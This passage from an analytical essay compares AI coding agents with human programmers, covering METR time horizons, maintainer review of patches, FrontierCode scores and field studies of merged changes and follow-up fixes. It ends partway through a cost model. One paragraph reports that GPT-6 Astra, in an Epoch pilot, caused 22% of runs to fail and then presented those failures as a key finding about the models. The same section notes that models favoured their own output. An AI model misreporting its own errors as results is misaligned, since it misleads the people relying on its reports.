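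The human curve also combines many people's results, whereas each agent has its own curve. Strong programmers still succeed on long tasks that weaker ones fail, so the combined curve declines more slowly than a typical individual's would and overstates that person's reliability on the longest tasks. A manager who wants to know whether an agent is more reliable than a particular employee would need that employee's results.

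### What a sound human baseline needs

Many reports on AI tests do not give enough information to judge their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 tests of models that work with images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for participants. No comparable audit of coding tests appears to exist. The same omissions would matter at least as much there, because a programmer given an hour will leave a different number of defects than one given a day.

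*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a report should disclose about its human participants: their number, qualifications and how the testers recruited them. The report should also describe the conditions and resources they had, give statistics on their performance and note any differences between their test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These requirements would suit coding tests with little change.

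Even when testers disclose their human results, they may have too few attempts to estimate the success rate on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. If two of four people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 93%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attempts. For a single eight-hour task, that could take up to 768 hours, nearly a third of the 2,529 hours METR collected for its whole original test. Testers can reduce the hours needed by pooling tasks of similar length, but this gives them a success rate for the group rather than for each task.

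A fair baseline would also assign tasks at random among programmers with suitable skills, because people who can choose their tasks will avoid the ones they expect to fail. Pay should reward a correct solution without making it profitable to quit. The testers should also record when and why each failed attempt ended. They can then tell wrong answers from abandoned attempts and use the time already spent as a lower limit on how long the task takes that person.

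METR's rules on tools show how hard it is to define equal conditions. It gave people and agents the same instructions and environment, but it banned AI tools on HCAST and allowed them on RE-Bench. A ban is right for measuring what people can do alone, but less suitable for predicting what a company would lose by replacing its programmers with agents, since most programmers now use AI at work.

Giving both sides equal time would also be unfair, because agents work much faster than people, and with no limit an agent could try far more approaches than a person could. A practical solution is to give each side enough time to finish and to report how the success rate changes with the time or money spent. Both should also have the same chances to run tests and correct their work, and anyone scoring solutions by hand should not know who wrote them.

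### Where the measurements stop being reliable

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the task set it introduced in January 2026. It added the warning in May, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

That set has 228 tasks. METR (2026) reports that 31 of them take eight hours or longer, but that it has measured human times for only five of those. It estimated the rest, and it judges that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data for fitting the curve of a model that completes most of them.

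Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The shape of the curve adds to the problem. METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, because the best-fitting curve was now steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

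Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that time spent reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer makes a task longer without making it harder. In the recordings Kwa and colleagues watched, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task this way.

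The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their absolute values. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by 10% or more. An error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler could not test the effect of stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

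METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

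## Whether maintainers would accept the work

Even if a patch passes every automated test, a maintainer may refuse it because it is hard to read, breaks something the tests don't cover or solves only part of the problem. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 by human programmers. They accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had already merged.

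### How METR ran the study

The patches came from 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR used existing runs by five models from 2024 and 2025: four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest being Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest.

METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to review it on GitHub as they normally would. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and rated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. They may sometimes have guessed the source anyway, by remembering a change that the project had merged or recognising an agent's style.

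The projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. It also told them not to require new tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. That instruction helped the agents, as did METR's removal of leftover debugging files from their patches.

METR's per-model counts add up to 265 patches that passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task.

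The next table shows approximate results. The agents' figures are averages over the five models, calculated from METR's counts and the gaps it reports.

| | Agents' attempts | Merged human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | 56% | 100% |
| Passed, and rated at least 80% complete | 32% | 85% |
| Passed, and accepted by a maintainer | 21% | 68% |

The agents' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below their test pass rate. Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the agents' and 68% of the humans'.

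Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others only for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality, an improvement that does not show up in the number of accepted patches.

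METR also calculated a time horizon under each standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. These values are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but the sixfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

### Adjusting for the refused human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR also reports the agents' acceptance rates as a percentage of that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores stay the same because all the human patches passed the tests. The adjustment reduces the average gap between test scores and acceptance from 35 percentage points to 24.

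Taken as a simple ratio, the 50% means that maintainers accepted the agent's patches half as often as merged human ones. METR also treats the adjustment as a correction for noise in the maintainers' decisions, and that requires stronger assumptions. Let q be the share of an agent's patches that deserve to be merged, g the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch, and f the chance that she accepts an undeserving one. The share she accepts, a, is then

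a = gq + f(1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (a − f) / (g − f)

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept no undeserving patches (f = 0) and 68% of deserving ones (g = 68%). If they also accept one undeserving patch in ten, the agent's 34% acceptance rate means that only 41% of its patches deserved acceptance. The value of g could be wrong too. If 15% of the human patches had real faults and maintainers refused all of those, they accepted 80% of the deserving human patches, and the agent's adjusted score would be about 43%. In both cases METR's adjustment overstates how many of the agent's patches deserved acceptance.

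The small number of human patches adds uncertainty. The maintainers accepted 32 of 47, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 54% to 80%. An adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere between about 43% and 63%, even if the agent's 34% were exact. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The average gap of 24 points could be anywhere from about 17 to 30 points over the same interval.

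The tests clearly overstated how many patches the maintainers would accept, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Measuring the human rate to within five percentage points would take about 330 patches.

The adjusted gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the data can't distinguish a stricter project from a stricter maintainer.

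### Why maintainers refused work that had been good enough

METR thinks personal judgement plays some part in the final decision, and the progress ratings support this. Maintainers rated 40 of the 47 human patches (about 85%) at 80% or higher. They refused 15, and only seven scored below 80%, so at least eight of the refused patches were nearly ready in the reviewer's own opinion.

The study can't show how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR randomly divided the patches between them instead of having both review the same ones.

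Maintainers may also now want documentation or a code style that the project did not require at the time of the original merges. The missing automated checks could also have led to refusals, since a maintainer who can't run them may ask for changes out of caution. METR did not measure either effect.

Some of the human patches probably had real faults, and the seven with low ratings are the most likely ones. If all seven were faulty, that would be 15% of the merged human changes, close to the 16% that the simple defect model predicted for 17-line changes at the time of merging. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a low rating can also mean that the maintainer would have preferred a different design, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed a far lower rate of follow-up fixes.

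### A finished change against a first attempt

Although the patches were unlabelled and had the same reviewers, the comparison was unequal because the human patches had already been through review and the agents' had not. The sample also left out human changes that the projects never accepted. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot produce acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

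For programmers' first submissions, the acceptance rate is presumably below 68%. If it were 45% (an invented figure), an agent with 34% acceptance would be at 76% of the human level instead of 50%. Researchers could measure it with METR's method by giving maintainers the first version of each human pull request, where GitHub still has it. (Acceptance rates in ordinary GitHub projects are a different measure, because authors there can revise their work before the decision.)

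### Newer models and a stricter standard

Much stronger models have appeared since the study, and its data are little help in predicting how they would do. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap might have been growing, stable or shrinking.

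The closest current substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse it. A patch that passes every blocker earns a weighted share of the points for all the criteria, including style and readability. The grader checks that the patch works, that it does not touch unrelated files, and that any tests the agent wrote fail on the old, faulty code. METR had told its maintainers to overlook missing tests, so FrontierCode is stricter on this point.

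Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, raised the standard again. The new tasks have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The launch results for some of the models were:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
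| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

These scores are averages of the points each patch earned, not acceptance rates. A patch can earn at most 100%, so the share of patches that clear all the blockers is at least as high as the score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore cleared them in at least 45.5% of its attempts, or about 54% if its successful patches earned 85% of the points on average.

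Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the task description may mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug also exists in a related part. The departures defect in the booking fix is of this type, so the programmer's first submission would have scored zero if the maintainer had made that defect a blocker.

How often real programmers would fail these criteria is unknown, because the launch results compare models only with one another. Some evidence suggests that programmers would fall well short of a perfect pass rate. Cognition found that checking solutions taken from the original projects often revealed subtle edge cases, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's merged code. The reference solution differs from the change that the project merged in 80% of the tasks. This suggests that some merged human changes would fail, but 80%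 is not the human failure rate, because a solution can also differ when the task has changed.

The same models scored between 9 and 27 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, as the tasks became larger and the criteria stricter. People would presumably have lost points too, which is why the missing human score matters. A simple way to find out would be to run the merged human changes through the same grader wherever the task is unchanged, though grading people's first submissions would be better still.

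Allowing only one attempt also lowers the agents' scores here. In one task from the original version, the agent had to send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, and the maintainer had decided that this flaw was enough to block the patch. The patch scored zero, although in a real project a reviewer would leave a comment and the author could correct the code in a few minutes.

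### When the grader is wrong

An automated grader can accept a faulty patch (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). For example, a faulty booking fix might pass because no test tries a departure on 29 February, while a correct patch might fail because a test requires an error message worded exactly like the original.

METR checked 27 tasks for false negatives and found one, or 3.7%, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), however, OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The findings could both be right if OpenAI concentrated on tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests would be more common.

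If the tests rejected many good patches (false negatives), the agents' true acceptance rate would be higher than 21%, because METR counted those patches as refused. METR's results hardly changed when it recalculated them with the 3.7% false-negative rate, but a rate near 19% would change them more.

FrontierCode's makers tried to reduce both kinds of error. Each task's author tested the grader with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to see whether it would pass, and then with a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether it would be rejected. When a correct patch uses different function names from the tests, a language model adapts the tests or the program so that they work together. This avoids some false negatives, but a model that changes too much could also hide a fault.

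Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Elsewhere in the article, they use the 81% figure for all misclassifications, compared with other leading benchmarks in general. Neither claim gives the number of errors that remain.

Outside checks of benchmarks are still incomplete. The research group Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" in its benchmark directory. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had verified one more benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

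### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch also tested models on its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task, with no human help.

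In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

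Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Leaving it out is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average score. If all tasks counted equally, adding a twelfth task with a perfect score would raise the average from 65% to about 68%.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that could affect any benchmark that uses a language model to judge quality. FrontierCode leaves less room for this bias because its graders check a patch against a written criterion.

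An employee standard describes the finished work that Epoch wants, not how much of it an employee achieves on a first attempt without asking questions. Hong and colleagues compare a cluttered chart by Fable 5.1 with a clean one by an Epoch designer, but a single chart can't establish a human success rate. METR's maintainers refused 32% of changes that their own projects had merged, so it would be surprising if Epoch's employees met every requirement on the first try.

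In Epoch's November results, no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. A contractor's work on that task would apparently fall short of the employee standard too, so whether the models were as good as people depended on which people Epoch compared them with.

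## What happens to agent and human changes in the same projects

The maintainers in METR's study judged patches that their projects were never going to use. Records from ordinary GitHub projects show how often maintainers actually merge agent and human changes, and how often someone has to repair a change afterwards.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison, examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 projects. It matched these with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without the agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

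Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the humans' went in exactly as first submitted. Among all pull requests, including rejected ones, the shares were 46% and 53%. The agent's first-pass failure rate was therefore about seven percentage points higher, though developers may have corrected some of its code before opening the pull request.

Matching by developer and project makes this comparison fairer than most, but the agent and the humans did different work. In a sample of the merged changes, 18.8% of the agent's changes and 4.5% of the human ones dealt with tests. The agent's changes were also about three times as likely to serve more than one purpose.

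The choice of projects has a large effect too. Most later studies use AIDev, a public data set of pull requests by five agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the part covering projects with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users. In these projects, maintainers had merged 59% of Claude Code's pull requests and 76% of the human ones. Both rates are far below those Watanabe and colleagues found, whose matching kept only developers with enough unaided pull requests in the same project. Maintainers probably already knew and trusted many of those developers.

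### Refusals are a poor measure of error

A maintainer may reject a correct change because someone else has already solved the problem, or merge a faulty one because nobody noticed the fault. Watanabe and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the 92 rejections of agent pull requests. In 64.1% of them, nobody had given a reason. In 12.0%, the project had chosen another solution. Another 5.4% had been opened only to trigger automated checks, and four pull requests were rejected for technical faults.

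Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 agent pull requests from AIDev, 353 rejected and 364 merged. They counted a rejection as a clear agent failure if, for example, tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Of the rejections, 35.7% met this standard. Another 31.2% involved the project's workflow, such as duplicate or abandoned pull requests, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

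The sample came from 9,799 pull requests, so these shares also give a rough estimate of how often the agents failed overall.

| | All five agents | Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests refused | 37% | 29% | 46% |
| Refusals with a clear agent failure | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Clear failures among all pull requests | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| The same, if every unexplained refusal was a failure | 25% | 24% | 25% |

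Maintainers refused Devin's pull requests far more often than Codex's, but the two agents' estimated failure rates are nearly the same. Much of the difference in acceptance seems to come from how people used the agents and how their projects worked.

Peralta and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from their results whether refused human changes contain fewer failures. In 15.4% of the merged changes, a reviewer had given feedback that led to revisions or had added corrections personally, so a merged change was not necessarily faultless at the first attempt.

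Acceptance also depends on the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that maintainers merged 71% of Devin's documentation changes but 43% of its bug fixes. For Codex, the figures were 92% and 82%. An agent will therefore look more reliable if it mostly writes documentation than if it mostly fixes bugs.

### Repairs within 30 days of the merge

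A repair after the merge is better evidence of a mistake. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged agent and human changes in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that might be a follow-up fix. A candidate had to meet four conditions:

1. The same project merged it within 30 days of the original change.
2. Its task label marked it as a fix.
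3. It edited at least one file that the original change had also edited.
4. At least one of the shared files was not boilerplate, such as a changelog that nearly every change touches.

Two programmers then read 50 candidate pairs and decided whether the later change fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the other 4,716 pairs. One of the programmers later checked 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes and agreed on 54 (90%).

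| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Merges followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| With a verified fix, adjusted for the model's false positives | 3.34% | 2.10% |

The difference between 3.68% and 2.34% is about one extra fix for every 75 agent merges. In the 218 projects with both agent and human merges, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

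Some of the excess may be due to the size of the changes. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request by Codex or Devin, the two agents with the most merges in this study, was about 20% longer than the median human one. If faults rise in proportion to length, adjusting for length would reduce the ratio from 1.62 to about 1.35.

The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent merges, people wrote 27.4%, and other agents wrote 3.0%. People wrote 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. At these shares, about 1.0% of agent merges and 2.1% of human merges led to a fix written by a person. People may still have had to notice the agents' faults, request the repairs and review them.

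Both fix rates are best read as lower limits. In the booking example, this method would probably have missed the departures defect, which was in another file, and the time-zone defect, which a guest might not encounter within 30 days.

A more serious concern is that the researchers looked for fixes only in the two groups of pull requests they were comparing, and the human group is only a sample. They would not count a fix that someone made in a pull request outside that sample. Since people make most of the fixes to human merges, the researchers would miss more faults in human merges than in agent merges.

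If the data contain all the repairs by agents but only half of those by people, the corrected fix rates would be nearly equal, at about 4.7% for agent merges and 4.4% for human ones. If the share of people's repairs in the data were below about 45%, human merges would have the higher rate. The actual share is unknown. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that the comparison holds because they applied the same rules to both groups, but the same rules can still miss more of one group's repairs. The direction of their result is therefore less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

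### Tracing bugs back to the change that caused them

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also started from AIDev but reached a different result. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human pull requests, all from Python projects. The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and took equal numbers of agent and human changes from each period.

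To find the bugs, they used SZZ, a method that works backwards from repairs. It has three steps:

1. Find the commits (saved sets of changes) that repaired a bug. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched the commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix".
2. List the old lines that each repair changed or deleted.
3. Use the project's history to find the commit that last edited those lines, and mark it as the source of the bug.

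A pull request counted as bug-inducing if it contained at least one marked commit. The share of bug-inducing pull requests was lower for agents than for people in all four periods. Only the difference in the last period was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. By this measure, agent changes were no more likely than human changes to introduce bugs, and possibly less likely.

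However, SZZ makes many mistakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a test in which the software they used found 67% of the commits known to have caused bugs, but only 39% of the commits it marked were real causes. A message such as "fix typo in manual" can start a false trace. A repair that only adds lines leaves no old line to trace. In the booking program, a repair to the departures check would lead SZZ back to whoever wrote the old copy, not to the programmer who overlooked that copy.

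False alarms can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 10% of human changes and 16% of agent changes introduce a bug, and SZZ correctly marks 6.7% of all human changes and 10.7% of all agent changes. If 39% of the marks on human changes are right, SZZ also wrongly marks about 10.5% of human changes. If it wrongly marks the same percentage of agent changes, the totals are about 17% and 21%, and the ratio between the groups shrinks from 1.6 to 1.2. But false alarms that affect both groups equally can't make the worse group look better than the other, so they don't explain why the agents did better.

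### Why the two studies disagree

A looser definition of a fix is not enough to explain the disagreement. Before verification, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' candidate fixes were nearly as rough as keyword matches, and more than four fifths turned out not to be direct fixes. Yet within the same projects, the odds of a candidate fix were still 1.41 times as high for agent merges as for human ones.

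The difference in where the researchers searched seems to matter more. SZZ works from a project's commit history, so it can find repairs made by people outside any sample. Two other studies that used commit histories also found that agents were not generally worse.

Kraishan's study followed the most-changed file of each merged pull request for 90 days and looked for commits that reversed earlier work. These commits followed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of the human ones. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. All these rates probably overstate how often anyone undid the original change, because a commit could reverse a different change to the same file. In addition, more than half of the agent changes came from projects that contributed no human changes to the comparison. If those projects were less active, they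 would have had fewer reversals regardless of who wrote the code.

The second is *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories. For more than 60 million bug fixes by people, it checked whether an agent had made the previous change to the same file. Each of the three agents it examined had done so less often than its share of all commits would predict. But the method leaves out fixes made by agents. If agents repair most of their own faults, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, counting only human fixes will make agents look better than they are.

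Neither of the conflicting studies matched individual changes by task, which probably favours the agents in both. Agents tend to do more documentation work than people, and changes to documentation seldom introduce bugs. This difference in tasks could explain the studies' disagreement only if it was larger in the Python projects. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) has a similar problem. It found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human ones. A breaking change can stop other code that relies on the program from working, but developers often make one deliberately, and people may do more of the work that requires it.

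Comparing unmatched tasks can also make agents look worse. *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a sponsored article by CodeRabbit, reports 1.7 times as many bugs in AI-written changes as in human ones, based on a scan of 470 public repositories. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The article doesn't say whether the changes were matched by task or project, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the quality of the code and how much from the kind of work.

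Language and timing could both help explain the difference between the studies. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only Python, while the follow-up-fix study covered projects in any language. Their data also run to 20 November 2025, almost five months after the end of the shared period in the other study, so the data include newer agents. The agents' bug rate fell between the second and third periods of a project's agent use, which is consistent with the agents improving. Part of the fall may have occurred because people had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

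Weaker review would let more agent defects get merged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development up to June 2026. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the merged changes made without AI, while the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. If half of the defects in a change survive without review and a fifth survive with it (invented figures), that gap would increase surviving defects by about 9%. This is far too little to explain an odds ratio of 1.62, although the review gap may have been wider in other projects in early 2025.

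Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could not show that more review meant fewer fixes. Across all projects, merged agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within a project, changes with ten times as many review items, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and changes with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also go wrong more often.

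The incomplete search for human repairs seems the most likely explanation for the disagreement, because it would raise the agents' relative fix rate and does not affect the other studies. Researchers could test this by repeating the follow-up-fix study with every pull request in the same projects. Until then, the field data don't show whether agents in 2025 introduced more or fewer defects per merged change than people did.

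### How the mix of projects can reverse a result

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of projects. The study covers 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code, which describes servers, networks and access rights so that a tool can set them up automatically. It separates "disclosed" agents, which opened the pull request themselves or left a signature on it, from "silent" agents, which left traces only in the commits of a pull request opened from another account, usually a developer's.

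| Merge rate compared with human changes, in percentage points | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| Adjusted for size, tool and month | +6.2 | −4.2 |
| Also comparing only within the same project | −4.0 | −10.4 |

Silent agents did worse than people within the same project, although they appeared to do much better overall. Developers tended to use them in projects where maintainers merged most changes anyway. Maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests in projects with silent-agent changes, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

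In an invented example, project A merges 90% of human changes and 86% of agent changes, while the stricter project B merges 70% and 66%. People send half of their changes to each project, but agents send 90% of theirs to A. Overall, the projects merge 80% of human changes and 84% of agent changes, so agents are four points ahead in the total even though they are four points behind in each project.

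About a third of the pull requests that appeared to come from people actually came from simple automation bots, which mostly update software versions. Projects merged only 51.8% of these, often because a newer update had replaced the old one. Leaving the bots in the human group would have lowered its merge rate from 79% to about 69%. Of the remaining pull requests, 12.3% contained traces of silent agents. Studies that identify agents only from the pull request itself will count these changes as human, which makes agent and human changes look more alike than they are.

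Even the difference within projects is an imperfect measure of quality. For silent agents, it was largest for version upgrades, at 11.6 points. Two of the researchers read ten such upgrades that were refused and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. Refusals of human changes were just as ambiguous, since an estimated 28.7% of those pull requests were never meant to be merged.

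Maintainers also merged more of Copilot's changes when a developer submitted them (86.6%) than when the agent opened the pull request itself (70.3%). Developers may have discarded or corrected the agent's worst attempts first. Some maintainers may also be more suspicious of work that an agent submits openly.

Barrak and colleagues also compared the code itself. They paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same project and about the same time, and looked for six kinds of questionable configuration, such as oversized servers or unlimited storage of logs. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of pull requests and people in 10.3%. The rates varied much more by task, reaching 39.4% for agents and 39.8% for people when the change created new infrastructure. These configurations may be wasteful but are not confirmed defects, so the result does not show that agents and people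 introduce equal numbers of bugs.

### Newer agents and private code

Most of the field data come from agents that are now well over a year old. The studies usually record the tool but not its underlying model, so the dates are the best guide to which version was used.

| Data | Agents | When the changes were made |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code | February to April 2025 |
| AIDev, as used by Kraishan, Peralta, Rahman, Takerngsaksiri and their colleagues | Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code | December 2024 to about the end of July 2025 |
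| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | The same five | November 2024 to November 2025 |
| Barrak and colleagues | Several, disclosed and silent | January 2025 to May 2026 |

The follow-up-fix comparison is even narrower than its data set because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ended it on 28 June 2025 to give both groups the same period. This left only four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot, so the excess of 1.62 mainly reflects early versions of Devin and Codex.

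Microsoft reports that over ten months, Copilot's coding agent opened 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime, a central part of the company's .NET software platform. Microsoft merged 535 of them, or 61%, close to the 60% that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated for Copilot in Python projects.

Evidence from private code is scarcer. The most informative study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), draws on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%, most steeply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

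The rate at which developers reverted merged changes stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. This is encouraging because the period includes much newer models than AIDev does, and the added changes were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. A large increase in defects per change should have shown up in these rates, unless people had also become worse at noticing defects. They may have, since each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

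The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and its developers chose when to adopt them. He and colleagues regard the effects they observed as an upper limit rather than an industry average. By April 2026, the company's pull requests per engineer had nearly doubled. If the share of changes needing repair stayed the same, each engineer's changes would also have needed nearly twice as many repairs.

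## Comparing humans and agents by the cost of a finished change

An agent can fail more often than a programmer and still cost less per finished change, because a failed attempt may use a few minutes of computing rather than half a day of a programmer's time. It can also work faster but cost more in the end if its faults get past the reviewer and do damage later. Comparing the two requires adding up all the costs of a finished change, including rejected attempts, the time people spend reading them, and the faults that nobody catches.

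### From one attempt to an accepted change

Suppose a worker, human or agent, submits a change, and a reviewer accepts or refuses it. After a refusal the worker tries again. Six quantities describe the process:

- q is the chance that an attempt is faulty.
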